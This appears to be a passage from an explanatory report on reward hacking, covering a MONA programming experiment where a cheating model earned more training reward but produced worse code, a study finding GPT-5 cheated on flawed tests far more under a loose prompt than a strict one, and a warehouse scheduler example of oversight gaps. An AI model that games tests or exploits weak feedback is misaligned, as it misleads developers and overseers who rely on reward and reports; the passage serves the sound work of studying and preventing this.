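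A developer could easily make this mistake in good faith. In the programming experiment with MONA, the model that cheated earned more reward in training, and only the separate tests showed that its code was worse. A developer who compared the two models by training reward would have chosen the wrong one.

An option to stop when a task is impossible is easier to keep because it has so little effect on other tasks. On a set of shorter programming problems, Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under a loose prompt and 1 percent under a strict one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. The choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference to performance on the original problems. But users can accidentally lose this protection by leaving the instruction out of their prompt.

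An engineer can treat q, λ, the planning horizon and the exit as safety constraints on the people who run the system. In the warehouse's control structure, changing the scheduler's settings would then be one of the manager's control actions, and the engineer would analyze it like any other. The manager's feedback consists of parcels per hour and incident reports, and neither would show that a new setting had made plan C more attractive.
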